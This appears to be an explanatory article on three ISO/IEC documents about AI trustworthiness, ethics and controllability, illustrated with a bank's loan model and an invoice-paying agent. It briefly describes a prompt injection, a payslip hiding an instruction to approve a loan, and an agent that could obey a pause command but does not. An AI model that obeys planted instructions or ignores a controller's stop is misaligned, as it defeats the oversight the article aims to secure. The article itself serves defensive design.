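# ISO/IEC TR 24028, TR 24368 and TS 8200: international guidance on trustworthy, ethical and controllable AI

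## What the three documents are and what an organization can claim from them

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish international technical standards. Their members are national standards bodies, such as the Bureau of Indian Standards and the United Kingdom's BSI. Their joint committee on information technology, JTC 1, has had a subcommittee on artificial intelligence, SC 42, since 2017. Three SC 42 documents concern how far people can trust an AI system. TR 24028 (2020) gives an overview of trustworthiness, and TR 24368 (2022) gives an overview of ethical and societal concerns. TS 8200 (2024) covers controllability, the property that lets someone outside an AI system intervene in it. Neither a technical report (TR) nor a technical specification (TS) is a full International Standard, which limits what an organization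 can claim from these documents.

### How SC 42 makes a document

SC 42 first met in Beijing in April 2018 and decided there to include societal concerns in its programme, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025). By September 2025 it had 49 participating members, 26 observing members, more than 800 experts and 40 publications. The American standards body ANSI runs the secretariat. ISO also lists outside bodies in liaison with SC 42, including the European Commission, the OECD and Consumers International. They contribute to the work but have no vote. SC 42's trustworthiness working group, WG 3, prepared all three documents.

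Experts write the text, and countries vote on whether to publish it. Part 1 of the ISO/IEC Directives, the common rulebook of the two organizations, sets out the procedure (ISO/IEC, 2026). A project begins with a proposal, and if the national bodies support it, a working group writes a draft. A draft International Standard then goes through an enquiry stage and an approval stage, with one vote for each country. Reports and specifications have a shorter process, in which the only compulsory step after the working group's draft is one eight-week ballot. A specification passes if two-thirds of the participating members that vote are in favour, while a report needs a simple majority. Abstentions and negative votes submitted without reasons are not counted.

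The *WG 3 Convenor Closing Report* by Filip (2024), who leads the trustworthiness group, records a ballot on whether to propose a project on the risks of generative AI, which ended 23 to 6 with 11 abstentions. Filip gives the support as 79.3%, which is 23 out of 29 and so excludes the abstentions. The specification on unwanted bias, TS 12791, passed by 28 to 1, also with 11 abstentions. An ISO/IEC specification can therefore be approved by fewer than thirty countries, even when more than a quarter of those that returned a ballot abstained.

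TS 8200 took two years and eight months to develop. ISO/IEC opened the project in August 2021, held the final ballot from 26 December 2023 to 20 February 2024, and published the specification on 10 April 2024.

### Reports inform, specifications can require

The Directives require a technical report to be "entirely informative in nature", with no requirements, recommendations or permissions. An organization therefore cannot conform to TR 24028 or TR 24368, and a certificate of conformity to either would be meaningless. An organization can truthfully say that it used TR 24028 to list threats, or that it modelled its ethics review on TR 24368. Anyone judging such a statement needs to know which clauses the organization used, for which system, and what it changed as a result.

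Technical Specifications cover subjects on which the technology is still developing or members cannot yet agree on an International Standard. ISO publishes them for immediate use and collects feedback, intending some to become full standards later. They may contain requirements, which the ISO and IEC drafting rules mark with "shall". The rules use "should" for a recommendation, "may" for permission and "can" for a possibility.

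ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), which is TS 8200, is primarily guidance, according to its introduction. Subclause 7.2 is headed "Requirements on controllability of AI systems", but subclause 8.4 gives "suggestions" for the development stage, and both annexes are informative. The overview in clause 5 states that those responsible for a system that can affect users, the environment or society "should" consider and practise controllability. This is a recommendation, so an organization that ignores it has not broken a requirement.

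In the original proposal, the points at which it must be possible to transfer control "should be considered" during design and implementation. The published introduction has the weaker wording "can be considered". Introductions are not binding, but the change shows why a reader has to check the verb before treating a sentence as an obligation.

An organization claiming conformity to TS 8200 therefore needs to state the edition, name the system and provide evidence for every applicable "shall". A system can depart from a "should" and still conform, though a careful assessor will want the reasons. The organization should also disclose who checked conformity, since SC 42 tries not to prescribe that. Filip reports that in October 2024 the trustworthiness group cut a passage on self-assessment and third-party audits from the scope of another project, on AI-enhanced nudging, to stay neutral on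 how conformity is assessed.

Following these documents is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. The cover of the TS 8200 ballot draft carried the usual reminder to reviewers that national regulations might refer to the text. Filip's 2024 list of open issues included a need for standards with verifiable requirements that regulators could use.

### Scope and declared limits

| Document | Published | Length | Force | Free to read |
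|---|---|---|---|---|
| TR 24028 | May 2020 | 43 pages | Information only | In full, in the Indian edition |
| TR 24368 | August 2022 | Over 40 pages | Information only | In full, in the Indian edition |
| TS 8200 | April 2024 | 34 pages | Can contain requirements | Up to the opening pages of clause 5 |

*Overview of trustworthiness in artificial intelligence* (ISO/IEC TR 24028, 2020) surveys ways to establish trust, such as transparency and controllability; engineering pitfalls and threats, with possible remedies; and ways to assess qualities such as reliability, safety and privacy. Levels of trustworthiness are expressly out of scope, and the report has no scale or pass mark, so a supplier that advertises a "high level of trustworthiness under TR 24028" is claiming a level that the report doesn't define. One of the report's stated goals is to help standards writers find gaps in existing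 standards, which may explain why it often names a problem and a family of remedies without giving instructions.

TR 24368 is written for a wider audience of technologists, regulators, interest groups and society at large. It covers principles, processes and methods, with one annex of AI principles documents and another of case studies. It does not advocate any single value system (ISO/IEC, 2022), so an organization has to choose and defend its own principles and cannot cite the report as proof that it chose well.

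TS 8200 provides a framework for organizations of any type that develop or use AI systems, and it applies over the whole life of the system. It covers how a controller observes and changes the state of a system, how control passes from one controller to another, and how to test all this. Its main declared limit is that it sets out the features that make control possible but leaves open whether a person or a machine uses them.

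### Trustworthiness, controllability and human oversight

TR 24028 defines trustworthiness as the "ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way", and the free Indian edition, the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Overview of Trustworthiness in Artificial Intelligence* (2022), uses the same wording. A stakeholder is any person, group or organization that can affect a decision or activity, be affected by it, or see itself as affected. Verification means confirming, with objective evidence, that a system fulfils specified requirements, so someone must first turn the expectations into requirements. A bank that calls its credit model trustworthy in this sense has to say whether it means the expectations of applicants or of its lending staff, write them as testable requirements, and keep the test results.

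Trust has a separate entry, as the degree to which a user or other stakeholder is confident that a system will behave as intended. People may trust an untrustworthy system, so a customer satisfaction survey cannot replace verification.

TR 24028 discusses controllability, including mechanisms by which an operator can take over from the AI system, but does not define it. ISO/IEC 22989, SC 42's standard vocabulary of AI from 2022, defines it as the property of an AI system that lets a human or another external agent intervene in its functioning. TS 8200 uses this definition, and uses the word in the same sense as TR 24028. It also defines a controller as an *authorized* human or other external agent who intervenes, so a hacker who takes over a system is not a controller.

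The related word "control" can mislead auditors because it has different meanings in TS 8200 and ISO/IEC 23894, the guidance on AI risk management. TS 8200 uses it in the engineering sense of comparing a system's output with the expected output and correcting the difference. ISO/IEC 23894 uses it to mean an organization's ability to influence or restrict activities that are sources of risk. A risk register that lists many "controls" in this second sense is not evidence that anyone can intervene in the system while it runs.

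"Autonomy" needs similar care. TR 24028, published in 2020, defines an autonomous system as one that follows its own rules as a result of self-learning, and a note adds that such systems are not subject to external control or oversight. Taken literally, this means an autonomous system could never be controllable. TS 8200 uses "automated" in its title, and most products sold as autonomous meet only a looser definition than the one in TR 24028.

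Human oversight means people monitoring an AI system with the knowledge, authority and means to intervene. None of the three documents includes the term in its definitions, but TS 8200 describes controllability as "a technical prerequisite of human oversight". People cannot oversee a system if they have no means of intervening in it. Controllability does not ensure oversight, however, because a fully controllable system can have another machine as its controller and nobody watching.

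### Editions, reviews and national adoptions in late 2026

All three documents are in force in their first editions. ISO/IEC list them at stage 60.60, the code for a published document. A document that the committee has decided to revise moves to stage 90.92, as the AI quality model ISO/IEC 25059 had done by October 2024.

SC 42 has been building on the documents instead of replacing them. The ethics report has a follow-on project, TS 22443, which gives guidance on addressing societal concerns and ethical considerations. It was due to be published by September 2025, but it was not among the publications SC 42 reported for the year to that month. A future International Standard on human oversight, 42105, takes its technical groundwork and terms from TS 8200. In 2024 the group aimed to publish it in March 2026. Anyone applying TS 8200 to oversight should first check the status of 42105.

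The vocabulary standard, ISO/IEC 22989, is also being amended. DIN, the German standards body, records that work on a second amendment began in October 2025. TS 8200 cites the 2022 edition by date, and under the rules for dated references only that edition applies, so a new definition of controllability would not automatically carry over. TR 24368 cites 22989 without a date, so the amended version would apply there.

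The 2026 Directives replaced periodic reviews with "stability dates". A committee names the year until which it expects a text to remain unchanged, and must decide before the end of that year whether to confirm, revise or withdraw the text. The limit for a first edition is five years, so the latest date for TS 8200 is the end of 2029. SC 42 may set an earlier year, and ISO and IEC post the actual date on their websites. By the same five-year count from publication, the period ended in 2025 for TR 24028 and will end in 2027 for TR 24368. Confirming a text can extend its period by up to 12 years.

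Several countries have adopted the texts, usually word for word:

- **India** adopted TR 24028 in January 2022 and TR 24368 in May 2023. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Compendium on Standardization for Artificial Intelligence* contains no Indian edition of TS 8200, though this is weak evidence, since TR 24028 is missing from the list as well.
- **The United Kingdom** adopted TR 24368 in September 2022 and TS 8200 in April 2024, according to BSI's page for *ART/1*, the British committee that mirrors SC 42.
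- **Canada** has an edition of TS 8200 from the standards organization CSA.
- **The Gulf states** have had one since 14 October 2025, when their joint standards organization, GSO, approved it.

A national or regional body that adopts one of these documents may call it a standard, but this doesn't change the document's force. Both Indian editions have "Indian Standard" on the cover, and the Gulf catalogue lists TS 8200 as a "Gulf Standard". A company that claims to meet the Indian Standard on AI trustworthiness is referring to a report that contains no requirements.

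Both Indian editions are free to read in full. The second is the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Overview of Ethical and Societal Concerns* (2023). The free preview of TS 8200 contains the scope, the definitions and the basic concept of controllability, and ends early in clause 5. The requirements in subclause 7.2 are only in the full document, which ISO sells for 159 Swiss francs, so nobody can check a claim of conformity from the free pages alone.

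### The difference from ISO/IEC 42001

Organizations that advertise an ISO certificate for AI usually mean ISO/IEC 42001, which SC 42 published in December 2023. It is an International Standard that sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines an organization uses to run and improve its AI work. ISO/IEC 42006, from July 2025, sets out the competence and rigour that certifiers need. In the United Kingdom, BSI lists the 2023 British edition of 42001 as withdrawn since 25 March 2026 and gives no reason. The international edition does not depend on the British one.

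A 42001 certificate applies to an organization, while TS 8200 treats controllability as a property of a particular AI system. An auditor may confirm that a company assigns responsibility for its AI systems and reviews their risks on schedule without testing whether an operator can stop one of them. A company can use the two reports, TR 24028 and TR 24368, as background reading for its management system, and ISO presents TR 24368 as a complement to 42001, but a certificate does not show that the company used either report.

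Certification of AI products is a separate matter. ISO/IEC 42006 can form part of wider schemes for products and services, and SC 42 and ISO's committee on conformity assessment now have a joint group working on schemes for AI systems. Until buyers can rely on such a scheme, they can learn whether a product is controllable in the sense of TS 8200 by asking the supplier for its evidence on each requirement and the name of whoever tested it.

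## How to list threats and ethical concerns with TR 24028 and TR 24368

TR 24028 describes threats and technical remedies, and TR 24368 adds ethical themes and a procedure for reviewing projects. Neither contains a ready-made form, so an organization has to use both to build its own register of threats and concerns. For example, a bank that uses a machine-learning model to approve or refuse loans would begin with the people the model affects.

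### Stakeholders, assets and values

Clause 6 of TR 24028 lists nine roles around an AI system, and one party can hold several of them. The roles are data sources, system developers, producers who build products on the system, users, toolmakers, testing agencies, the wider society, associations that represent individuals, and governance organizations. In the bank's case, a credit bureau may supply the data and a vendor may supply the model, which the lending staff use.

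A refused applicant is harder to classify and may not know that the model exists, but TR 24028 counts such people as stakeholders. The later vocabulary standard, ISO/IEC 22989, has a separate role for them, the "AI subject", which would be useful in the bank's list.

An asset is anything that has value to a stakeholder. The bank's assets include its reputation, the trained model and the repayment records used to train it. The applicant's assets include time and autonomy, both of which TR 24028 lists. Values are the beliefs and standards a stakeholder tries to follow, and they differ between cultures and between banks and borrowers.

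Each entry in the register should specify "who trusts whom in what aspects of AI development and use". For example, "Applicants trust the bank to judge them only on their finances" is a usable entry, but "the model is trustworthy" is too vague. If the bank later uses the model for mortgages, the entry needs review because the context has changed.

Stakeholders' expectations often conflict. Applicants want detailed reasons for a refusal, but the bank fears that such detail will help fraudsters. TR 24028 provides shared terms for discussing this disagreement but no rule for settling it.

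Other expectations are hard to verify. Software testers have an "oracle problem" when they can't tell whether a test has succeeded. The bank has this problem because it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. TR 24028 describes one partial remedy, metamorphic testing, in which testers compare how outputs change across related inputs. For example, raising only an applicant's income should not turn an approval into a refusal. This test can reveal inconsistency, but it can't show that the original decision was right. The bank should therefore mark the expectation "no creditworthy applicant is refused" as unverified, and it cannot call the model trustworthy in that respect under TR 24028's definition.

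### Vulnerabilities and remedies

Clause 8 covers vulnerabilities and clause 9 covers remedies, but the two don't match item by item, so the reader has to pair them. The pairing below also draws on remedies from other clauses.

| Vulnerability | Example in a loan model | Remedies in TR 24028 |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Fraudsters plant repayment records that the model learns from | Filtering of training data |
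| Adversarial inputs | An applicant alters small details until the model approves | Varied and noisy training data, robustness tests |
| Model stealing | A rival sends many applications and trains a copy on the answers | Protected hardware, which does not stop copying through queries |
| Privacy threats | Someone links anonymized loan records to named people | De-identification, contracts on data use, privacy metrics |
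| Bias | Past refusals of one group shape new decisions | Checks on data sources, correction in training, regular reviews |
| Unpredictability | A retrained model refuses people it used to approve | Tests under many conditions, fail-safes |
| Opaqueness | Staff cannot give an applicant a reason | Access to data and methods, explanations |
| Faulty specification | The bank specifies low default rates and omits fair treatment | Full analysis of the setting, testable requirements |
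| Misuse by people | Staff accept every recommendation unread | Labels, realistic claims, research on human factors |
| Hardware faults | A memory error changes a score unnoticed | Duplicate components, checks while running |

The longest part of clause 8 concerns mistakes in building the model. One is target leakage, where the training data contain information that will not exist when the model makes a real decision. For example, a model trained on old loan files that record visits from a debt collector will look very accurate in tests but do badly on new applicants. Another is overfitting, where a model learns the quirks of its training data and predicts poorly on new data.

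Developers also have to choose a cut-off score. A stricter cut-off prevents more bad loans but wrongly refuses more applicants. Under TR 24028, developers make this choice together with "business users". Applicants are harmed by wrongful refusals but have no part in the choice, so a bank that took clause 6 seriously would include someone to represent them.

TR 24028 acknowledges that some remedies are weak. New defences against adversarial inputs often fail within weeks, and efforts to reduce bias against one group have increased it against another. Better reliability can even increase misuse, because people over-rely on systems that seldom fail.

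TR 24028 illustrates three kinds of explanation with a credit decision in which gender weighed heavily. A *causal* explanation reports that weight to show how the algorithm reached its result. An *epistemic* explanation shows how gender relates to repayment, and a *justificatory* explanation shows by what standard the bank may use gender. A bank that sends applicants a list of influential factors gives only a causal explanation, but an applicant who wants to contest a refusal usually needs a justificatory one.

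### One threat traced through the risk chain

Clause 5.4 adapts the general risk management standard, ISO 31000, into a chain of four steps. An organization starts from its objectives and identifies what threatens them, which TR 24028 calls "control objectives". For each of these it selects controls, meaning types of mitigation, and then specific measures that suit its policy and circumstances. A bank worried about data poisoning might fill in the chain like this:

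| Step | Entry for the loan model |
|---|---|
| Objective | Security of lending decisions |
| Control objective | Data poisoning: a fraud ring repays small loans under invented profiles, so that the retrained model approves similar profiles for large loans |
| Controls | Checks on new training data and on every retrained model |
| Measures | Hold new records for 90 days; send clusters of near-identical profiles to an investigator; test each new version on a fixed set of past cases; keep the last approved version ready to restore |

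Information security specialists may expect a "control objective" to be a desired result, such as keeping planted records out of the training data. Either usage works if it is consistent throughout the register.

The bank then has to test the measures and keep reviewing them. Its staff could add fake profiles to a copy of the training data and count how many the filter catches. TR 24028 does not set a passing score, so the bank has to choose one and justify it.

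A measure that serves one objective can damage another. TR 24368 includes a credit-scoring case in which data from very rural areas are noisy and have many missing values. A filter that removes odd-looking records could remove rural borrowers' records along with fraudulent ones, and the retrained model would then score rural applicants using less data. The chain has no step for catching this, so the bank should add one and check each measure against its other objectives before adopting it.

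### The little that TR 24028 contains on control

Clause 9.4, on how an operator can take over from an AI system, is less than a page long. The first question to settle is "who is offered what control over whose AI systems", since vendors, service providers, users and regulators may all have a claim to some control. The bank would have to decide whether the vendor may change the model remotely, whether a loan officer may overturn a refusal, and whether a regulator can have the model suspended.

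The clause describes two human roles. Decision makers weigh the system's output and can decide otherwise. Domain experts check results and give feedback, because they may spot a spurious correlation that the data alone would not reveal. Neither role includes stopping the system, and the clause doesn't specify how fast a takeover must work, what state it should leave the system in, or how to test it. Clause 9.9, on functional safety, adds a monitor that keeps decisions within a tolerable range or puts the system into a defined state. A bank could use such a monitor to halt automatic approvals when the daily approval rate jumps.

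TR 24028 calls the two roles "human-in-the-loop control points". In TS 8200, a control point is part of a system's interface, such as a switch. A supplier who offers monthly feedback from a credit expert therefore has a control point only in TR 24028's sense.

Clause 7.1 of TR 24028 uses "autonomous system" for any system that operates relatively independently. A register should use this looser sense, because the report's formal definition rules out external control and oversight.

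### Fourteen ethical themes

TR 24368 groups ethical principles into fourteen themes. The grouping follows a study by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, which analysed 36 sets of AI principles published from 2016 to 2019. Eight themes come from that study:

- accountability
- fairness and non-discrimination
- transparency and explainability
- professional responsibility
- promotion of human values
- privacy
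- safety and security
- human control of technology

The other six come mainly from ISO 26000, ISO's guidance on social responsibility. They are community involvement, respect for the rule of law, respect for international norms of behaviour, environmental sustainability, labour practices, and human-centred design, which has its own standard, ISO 9241-210.

Clause 8 turns the themes into questions of varying quality. A bank can usefully check whether its data carry historical bias, or whether it refuses a service entirely to people who withhold some of their data. It cannot answer the question about whether judges understand AI well enough. The question of whether an organization is "open and trustworthy" is also less useful, because few will answer no. It makes sense to keep the questions for which somebody can name evidence, and to record why the others were dropped.

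TR 24368 acknowledges that principles can contradict each other, and it doesn't rank them. For example, under a privacy principle the bank should collect only the data it needs for lending, but under a fairness principle it should compare outcomes across ethnic groups, which requires knowing applicants' ethnicity. The bank has to choose how to handle the conflict, perhaps by letting a separate team hold the ethnicity data for testing only, and write down what it gave up.

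The case studies in annex B are prompts rather than complete analyses. The credit-scoring case lists fairness, transparency and professional responsibility. It omits privacy and human control, even though the model uses personal data and can affect who gets a loan. Several cross-references are also wrong. Annex B points to 6.2.10 for the rule of law, which is in 6.2.11, and clause 6.1 cites clause 9.9.1 of TR 24028 for material in 8.9.1.

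The two reports define "abuse" and "bias" differently, so anyone merging them into one register also needs to check the definitions. In TR 24028, "abuse" means setting up a system without adequate respect for its users' interests, for instance by making it hard to override. In TR 24368, it means harm from using a system in an area it was not designed or tested for. TR 24028 defines bias as favouritism, while TR 24368 defines it as a systematic difference in treatment, which need not be unfair.

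### Principles, exclusions and project review

Clause 7 of TR 24368 describes how an organization can apply the themes. The organization adopts its own principles, preferably as clear public statements of what it will and won't do, and updates them regularly. It also keeps a separate list of applications it will never pursue. A bank, for example, might rule out scoring people on their private messages. The stated reason for the list is that AI principles tend to be utilitarian, so a large enough benefit could excuse almost any harm unless the application is ruled out completely. That premise is doubtful, because many sets of principles are statements of rights, but a firm list is still useful when an exception would be profitable.

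New projects go to a review body whose members have a range of disciplines and outlooks. One team can handle routine cases while a more senior group takes the hardest ones, including conflicts between principles. The body needs a procedure for staff to flag projects, written protocols, people to develop technical fixes, a record of precedents, and follow-up checks that teams carried out its decisions. Outside experts can take part.

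The ethical review itself has five steps. Suppose the bank's developers want to add applicants' postcodes to the model:

1. **Identify the ethical issue.** Using postcodes may be legal and improve accuracy, but a postcode can stand in for ethnicity or poverty.
2. **Get the facts.** The reviewers ask the developers how much accuracy the postcode adds, and ask people from the affected areas or a consumer group what harm they expect.
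3. **List and evaluate alternatives.** The bank could drop postcodes, use larger areas, or have staff check every refusal in which the postcode mattered. The reviewers compare each option with the bank's principles.
4. **Decide and act.** They record the decision and its reasons, and name the people who will carry it out and monitor the results.
5. **Reflect on the outcome.** They consider whether anyone could have noticed the problem earlier and whether the solution would work elsewhere.

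The procedure is most likely to fail at the first step, because developers who see nothing wrong with postcodes will not flag the project. TR 24368 recommends ethics training for all staff, which helps, but a bank could also send every new data field to the review body automatically. TR 24368 also doesn't specify that the review body can stop a project. An outsider judging a company's ethics review should ask for an example of a project that the review blocked or changed.

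### Human control as review of decisions

TR 24368 treats human control mainly as the review of decisions. Under clause 6.2.8, important decisions should remain open to human review, and people affected by automated decisions should be able to request it. For high-risk systems, this can mean that a qualified person authorizes each decision. The clause also covers letting people opt out of automated decisions. Finally, it covers thinking critically about when to delegate decisions to AI and how the system can hand control to a person in a way they understand.

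Clause 8.2.10 has four questions on human control: whether the system needs a qualified human in the loop, whether measures exist against abuse, misuse and disuse, whether documents state where and for whom the system works well, and whether a human operator can safely take control when needed. A further question, whether anyone can disable the system if it departs from intended outcomes, is under accountability in 8.2.3, so a reader who checks only 8.2.10 will miss it.

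This approach suits a loan model, which makes one decision per applicant and leaves time for an appeal. The bank still has to define "important", "high-risk" and "qualified" itself, and applicants who don't know that a machine decided are unlikely to request a review. The approach suits AI agents less well, because an agent that gathers documents, orders credit checks and writes to applicants takes many small actions, and a person who authorizes only the final approval has not reviewed the earlier ones.

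Annex A surveys AI principles from around the world and goes a little further than the main text. It includes a Russian industry code that covers control of the recursive self-improvement of AI systems, but the report gives no procedure based on it.

### Objections to value-neutral ethics

TR 24368 favours no value system, so it can support opposite conclusions. Two banks could follow the five steps and truthfully cite the report, even if one accepts postcodes and the other rejects them. A company could also choose easy principles, pass its own review and advertise the result. However, the report is not completely neutral, because clause 5 describes international human rights as fundamental moral principles to which every person is entitled.

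Annex A of TR 24368 reports published criticism of who gets to write AI ethics principles. An analysis by the development foundation AI4DA found that principles documents came mostly from rich countries, with Africa, Central Asia and Central and South America badly under-represented. An article on AI research in Africa, where outsiders have a history of imposing their values, criticizes the assumption that norms are universal. The Berkman Klein study covers documents of the kind AI4DA criticized, so the fourteen themes may share the imbalance.

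The same objection applies to standards committees. India's committee approved fourteen delegates for SC 42's October 2024 meeting, according to the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Thirty Seventh Meeting of Artificial Intelligence Sectional Committee, LITD 30* (2024). Eight came from companies, including Infosys, Intel and Samsung, and three from universities. No trade union or consumer group is on the list. Three delegates were listed to work on SC 42's new ethics guidance. One worked for Infosys and another for Tata Consultancy Services, while the third has no employer listed in the agenda. This is one delegation from one country, and companies do have much of the expertise, but the delegation had no evident representative of the people AI systems are used to judge.

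The best reply is that shared terms and disclosure are useful whoever writes them. TR 24028 argues that a shared vocabulary lets people who disagree about what matters at least see where they disagree. ISO/IEC likewise present TR 24368 as a support for dialogue and a foundation for impact assessments. Disclosure helps because when a bank publishes a list of things it will never do, journalists and customers can check whether it keeps to the list. This defence works only for organizations that publish their choices, and a technical report cannot require publication.

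### Newer threats and newer guidance

TR 24028 dates from May 2020, before general-purpose language models came into wide use. It covers chatbots that pass as human, but not hidden instructions in a prompt, invented facts, or agents that act on their own output. A bank that uses a language model to read loan documents faces a threat missing from the 2020 list, because an applicant could upload a payslip with a hidden instruction to approve the loan.

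SC 42 set out many of the missing risks in a proposal for a new specification, TS 25568, ISO/IEC's *Guidance on addressing risks in generative AI systems* (2024). They include:

- false output, known as hallucination, and errors that mislead other software;
- attacks through prompts, and manipulation of models that learn from user feedback;
- over-reliance that leaves people open to manipulation;
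- leaks of sensitive information and infringement of copyright;
- easier access to knowledge about weapons and malware.

The proposal mentions AI agents only as something that generated content can power, so the bank would still have to list the actions an agent could take and the accounts it could reach. The proposed project leader works for Alibaba, which develops generative AI. ISO lists the specification as under development, at the stage where the committee studies a draft. SC 42 has also drafted definitions of generative AI in an amendment to its vocabulary standard, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2025).

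The successor to TR 24368, TS 22443 (*Guidance on addressing societal concerns and ethical considerations*), is closer to publication. It covers how an organization can identify and address these concerns throughout a system's life, and builds on existing standards for governance, management systems and impact assessment. ISO/IEC registered the project in September 2023 and moved it to the approval stage on 18 May 2026. Until it is published, ISO/IEC 42005, on AI impact assessment, is the obvious standard to use alongside the five-step review.

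The generative AI proposal also points out that existing ISO standards don't settle who is responsible for which generative AI risk, and that giving a task to a party that can't control the risk wastes resources. If the bank builds its loan assistant on another company's model, only that company can retrain the model, while the bank decides which documents the assistant reads and whether it can approve a loan. The register therefore needs to name, for each threat, a party that can act on it.

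## How to design and test control of an AI system with TS 8200

TS 8200, *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems*, covers how to build and test a takeover of control, which clause 9.4 of TR 24028 leaves open. The proposal for TS 8200 starts from the problem that nobody can fully explain some AI systems, such as those based on deep neural networks. Their behaviour is uncertain and can expose people to unpredicted hazards, so someone outside the system must be able to intervene. The proposal calls for handovers of control that are easy, stay within reasonable limits of time, space, energy and complexity, and interrupt both sides as little as possible. The published introduction keeps this aim but qualifies it with "ideally".

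In the ISO/IEC draft of December 2023, controllability supports safety for users, and the final text of TS 8200 adds "other persons".

The standards seller iTeh shows the rest of clause 5 and the start of clause 6, which are not in the free preview, in its online catalogue. Only the headings are public for the text after that.

To illustrate the terms, suppose a company has an AI agent that pays its suppliers' invoices, and a clerk who can take over from it.

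### Two conditions and two systems

An AI system can be controllable under TS 8200 if it can represent its states to a controller well enough for the controller to act on them, and if it can accept and execute the controller's instructions, which then change its state. The invoice agent fails the first condition if the clerk sees only a daily total, because the money has gone before anything looks wrong. It fails the second if the clerk can watch every payment live but cannot stop one.

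TS 8200 treats a controllable AI system as two systems, one that realizes AI and one that realizes control, because controllability by definition involves an external agent. An AI system therefore does not control itself. In the example, the first system reads invoices and issues payments. The second includes the monitoring screen, the software behind the pause button, and whoever operates them. If the first system stops by itself when an invoice looks odd, that is useful, but it is not evidence of controllability.

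TS 8200 uses "external" more loosely than many buyers would expect. The controlling system can be part of the same product as the system it controls, and it can use AI too. Clause 5.1 allows an external agent to learn its control logic through reinforcement learning, in which software learns from rewards. Clause 5 does not require the two systems to run on separate machines. If they share a server, one crash could disable both the pause button and the screen that would have shown the problem, so an assessor should ask what the two systems share.

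### States that a controller can recognize

A state is a stage or phase of a system's operation. ISO/IEC make four recommendations for designing states:

- Each state means something in the business that the system serves.
- It lasts long enough for people to test it and act on it.
- Qualified people can observe it, for example through logs.
- A defined set of operations leads into it.

The designers of the invoice agent might start with the states "paying", "paused" and "manual" (the clerk releases each payment). This list has a serious gap because it doesn't distinguish paying real invoices from paying forged ones. The designers need another state, "paying wrongly", and an observable sign of it, such as a jump in payments to recently changed bank accounts. Under the fourth recommendation, testers also need a way to put a test copy of the agent into that state, for instance by feeding it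 forged invoices.

A safe state neither has nor leads to unwanted consequences or loss of control. Every other state is unsafe, including an uncertain one. An out of control state is an unsafe state in which the system cannot listen for or execute feasible control instructions. TS 8200 lists causes including lost communication, lack of resources and security problems. If the invoice agent misses a pause command because its server is overloaded, it is out of control even if every payment it makes is correct. If it could obey the command but doesn't, that is a separate problem.

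A system can be in an unsafe state even when it operates as specified, and a failure doesn't always put it in one. ISO/IEC's example of a failure that doesn't is a credit system that blocks a loan because it wrongly predicts that the applicant won't repay. The applicant might consider that state unsafe, because a wrongful refusal is an unwanted consequence for them and the definition doesn't specify whose wishes count. Designers should therefore record who could still be harmed by each state they call safe.

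According to ISO/IEC, a deep learning system can always have states that its designers haven't identified, because nobody can determine all of a model's possible outputs in advance. A cautious designer would treat any unfamiliar combination of readings as unsafe.

### Changes of state that fail or cannot be undone

A controller, an outside event or the system's own rules can trigger a change of state. TS 8200 recommends identifying target states, the ones stakeholders accept, during design and development, and then verifying and validating the transitions to them.

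A transition has up to two parts. In the launching part, the system starts the internal operations it needs. In the adaptation part, if there is one, the surroundings react and the system adjusts. TS 8200 gives the example of a vehicle that speeds up, meets more resistance and adjusts its stability settings until it reaches the higher speed. Testers should therefore time a transition until the new state is stable, not just until the system acknowledges the command.

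If a transition fails, the system can return to its original state, and then retry or stay there. This is a poor fallback for a stop command, because it returns the system to the state the controller wanted to end. If an invoice agent fails to pause and goes back to paying, it keeps losing money. Its designers need a different fallback, such as having the bank block the account.

ISO/IEC recommend careful thought about irreversible side effects in fields such as manufacturing. Payments need the same care because they can't be reversed once the bank no longer allows the company to cancel them.

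### Control points and handovers

The span of control is the set of switches, functions and other control points that serve a specific purpose. To limit the damage from forged invoices, the clerk needs to pause new payments and cancel pending ones, so a span that contains only the pause button is too small.

TS 8200 describes two ways to provide control. Designers can build facilities specifically for control, or controllers can use ordinary functions that happen to provide it. Setting the account's daily payment limit to zero is an ordinary banking function that would stop the agent's payments even if the pause button failed.

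Control is effective only if the controller acts while control is still possible with acceptable side effects, uses the correct span, and gets the intended result. For example, pausing a system after the money has gone is not effective control, even if the pause itself works perfectly.

In a transfer of control, one controller releases a set of control points (disengagement) and another takes them over (engagement, which can include a confirmation). The transfer does not itself apply any control, so a clerk who has taken over the invoice agent still has to pause it. Measurements of takeover time should therefore include both the handover and the first instruction. It may be better to give the clerk permanent control of the pause button, so that pausing requires no transfer.

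TS 8200 recognizes uncertainty on both sides of a transfer. The agent may be halfway through a payment, and the clerk may not know which payments are pending or who now has control. The definitions of engagement and disengagement also allow a gap in which one controller has given up control and nobody has taken over. A simple fix is for the old controller to keep the control points until the new one confirms.

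*On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (2025) points out that designers who let people interrupt or take over an AI agent also have to decide what happens to actions in progress or just completed. The agent could abort at once or finish the current step, and a takeover may need a safe way to reverse recent steps. Designers can use TS 8200's concept of an atomic operation, which a system is guaranteed either to perform or not to perform. If a payment and its entry in the accounts form one atomic operation, a takeover can't leave a paid invoice marked as unpaid, in which case the next controller might pay it again.

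### Similar terms in other standards

ISO/IEC 25059, the quality model for AI systems, includes user controllability, which the website iso25000.com summarizes as the degree to which a user can adequately intervene in the system's operation. According to ISO/IEC, 25059 emphasizes the interface, while TS 8200 is more about the functions that make control possible. A clear pause button might do well in an interface review, but it provides no control if its command goes to a server that is down. A reliable stop function that only engineers can operate makes the system controllable but doesn't help the clerk who uses it.

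The draft second edition of 25059, CEN's *Quality models for AI systems* (2025), keeps user controllability and lists intervenability separately. National bodies voted on it until 12 March 2026. The draft leaves the testing of AI systems to another series, ISO/IEC 42119.

Functional safety is the part of overall safety that depends on safety-related systems working correctly. ISO/IEC TR 5469, the report on AI and functional safety, uses "control" to mean both reducing risk and controlling equipment. Only the second meaning matches TS 8200, so neither a hazard analysis nor a risk register is by itself evidence that an AI system is controllable.

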